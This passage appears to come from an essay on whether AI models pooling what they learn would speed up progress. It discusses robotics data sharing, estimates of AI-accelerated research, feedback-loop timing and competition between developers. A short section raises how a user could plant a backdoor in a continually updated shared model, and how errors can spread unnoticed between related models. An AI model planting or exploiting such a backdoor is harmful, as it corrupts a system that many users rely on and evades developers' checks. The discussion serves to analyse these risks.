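Patel counts fewer than five prominent "AI minds" today and says they are very similar because developers train them on roughly the same data. That means o is high in the formula, so pooling would add little. The distillation experiments fit this view, since a student learned nothing new from a larger teacher that had trained on the same samples.

He expects the models to grow apart once they learn from experience, because each will have different experience. Pooling what they learn would then be more useful. But the knowledge that made each model different would come from its company's own customers, and the company would be least willing to share that knowledge with a rival.

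Robotics shows what pooling can do when the participants have different experience. Robot data is scarce because somebody usually has to operate a robot to produce it. In 2023 Google DeepMind and more than 30 university laboratories combined their recordings in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a network trained on the collection succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their robots. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, the same network did no better than one trained on that data alone, and only a much larger network benefited from the pooled data.

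The laboratories pooled recordings rather than weights, and one network learned from the whole collection. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to a trade in learned content. The project's successors also released weights. A laboratory can now download OpenVLA, a 2024 model with seven billion weights trained on about 970,000 recordings from the collection, and fine-tune it for its own robot, so it benefits from what the network learned from everyone's data. What that robot then learns reaches the other laboratories only if its laboratory publishes the recordings or the new weights.

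The participants were mostly academics, who gain from being cited, and few sell robots. Their success is good evidence that pooling experience helps, but weaker evidence that competing companies would do the same.

### Experiments, computing power and time

Research tends to get harder as a field advances. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by Bloom and colleagues which found that progress took more and more research effort across many industries and products. Writing, printing and computer networks have helped counter this by letting more people work in parallel and sparing them from redoing others' work. Pooled learning would help in the same way, but progress speeds up only when such help outweighs the growing difficulty.

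Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. In this loop, more capable models make research more productive, and the research finds more efficient ways to train even more capable models. They measured ability on Epoch AI's index and worked out how strong the loop would have to be to sustain that acceleration.

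The estimate is based on the rough observation that research effort and training efficiency have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort yields roughly 1% more efficiency in the long run. Each 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, it leads to about one further point (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1), and the process sustains itself.

They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit, and 9% growth per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At that rate, one point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about 0.3, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 points including the first. Feedback of this strength makes progress considerably faster,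 but it doesn't sustain itself.

The fourfold gain comes from engineers' reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it's very likely too high. A smaller gain would put the real figure further below 15%. They also think the benefit per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add. Companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running models for research, so several other inputs are guesses. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, two of the economists call the calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

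By the same rough arithmetic, if pooling between companies made research 40% more productive once, the index would rise by a little over 2 points directly and by about 5 with the feedback. After this jump, progress would return to its earlier pace. Pooling would bring the 9% closer to 15% only if it made each new model more useful to research than it would otherwise have been.

A shortage of computing power could hold this back. AI researchers that multiplied without getting more chips for experiments would soon be waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, and call its findings inconclusive. Unlike extra researchers, shared results would reduce the need for chips, since a company that can read the outcome of a rival's experiment doesn't have to repeat it.

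Patel's forecast relies on a different loop, in which models get better at their work by gathering data from it. Cunningham and colleagues include such a loop in their theory but left it out of their 9% estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower. The estimate is therefore not evidence for or against Patel's forecast.

Slow feedback is a good reason to expect slow progress even with pooled learning. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the time it takes to go around a feedback loop is pivotal, and that growth can shoot up towards infinity only if this time rapidly shrinks towards zero. An AI copy that plans a building finds out whether the plan was good only when the building is up, and merging two sets of weights in minutes doesn't shorten that wait. Software is an exception because a program can be tested within seconds of being written, so pooled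 learning would probably speed up programming long before it sped up construction.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* answers such worries by arguing that the first superhuman AI researchers would invent algorithms that learn from far less data. An AI might then need no more examples of a job than a person does, and a developer could collect them in a few months. This argument depends on an invention that nobody has made yet. Such an algorithm would also make pooling less important, because an AI that can learn a job from a handful of examples has little need for the experience of a million copies. The company with the algorithm could keep it secret, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Hanson's.

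### Errors that travel with the knowledge

Pooling spreads mistakes the same way it spreads knowledge. If five models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five learned the same mistakes from one teacher model, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistakes. Companies that pool what their models learn therefore become less able to catch each other's errors.

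The subliminal learning experiments suggest that such errors can spread unnoticed, most reliably between models with the same origin. A pool of copies from one company is therefore the best suited to sharing knowledge, but also the most exposed to shared faults.

Another risk of combining lessons from all users is that one of them could plant a backdoor in the main model, and Patel asks how a developer could prevent this. If each user had a separate copy, the damage would affect only that user. Patel also points out that checks before release make less sense for a model that changes every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. A careful developer would want to test every pooled update as well, which would lengthen each pass through the loop.

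### Who would share, and with whom

Patel argues in the 2025 essay that if companies can copy skilled AI workers at will, their advantage will lie in data and models that others can't get. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it. Easy copying within firms would thus lead them to guard their data and models more closely from outsiders.

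Continual learning would add to this. Customers can now switch between AI models easily. In Patel's 2026 forecast, leaving a model that has learned a company's business would be like dismissing an employee with months of knowledge and training a new one. Developers might charge less to customers who let the model learn from their work, or refuse their best models to those who don't. The most popular model would get the most experience, which would make it more popular, so Patel expects the rewards for being ahead to grow.

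This is Hanson's cumulative advantage, and here it supports Yudkowsky's position. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a self-sustaining acceleration, developers with nearly equal technical skill could end up with very unequal power. This is because, as in the opening example, a fixed delay leaves a developer more points behind when everyone moves faster.

Patel doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable. Firms grow when it becomes cheaper to coordinate work inside them than to buy it from others, and AI copies that share what they know would make internal coordination much cheaper. But a firm also needs profits and losses to detect when its plans are wrong, and the larger it gets, the more easily its internal goals can drift from what customers want.

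A company that wants to learn from its customers also has to release its best model to them. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would have lost four months of experience, and a rival with a slightly worse model could have used that time to catch up. Earlier release also lets followers start collecting the model's answers sooner. In the opening example, if the leader's speed doubles but the follower's delay falls from five months to two and a half, the gap stays at 5 points. The follower would get the skills that the answers reveal, but not what the leader's model has learned about each customer's business.
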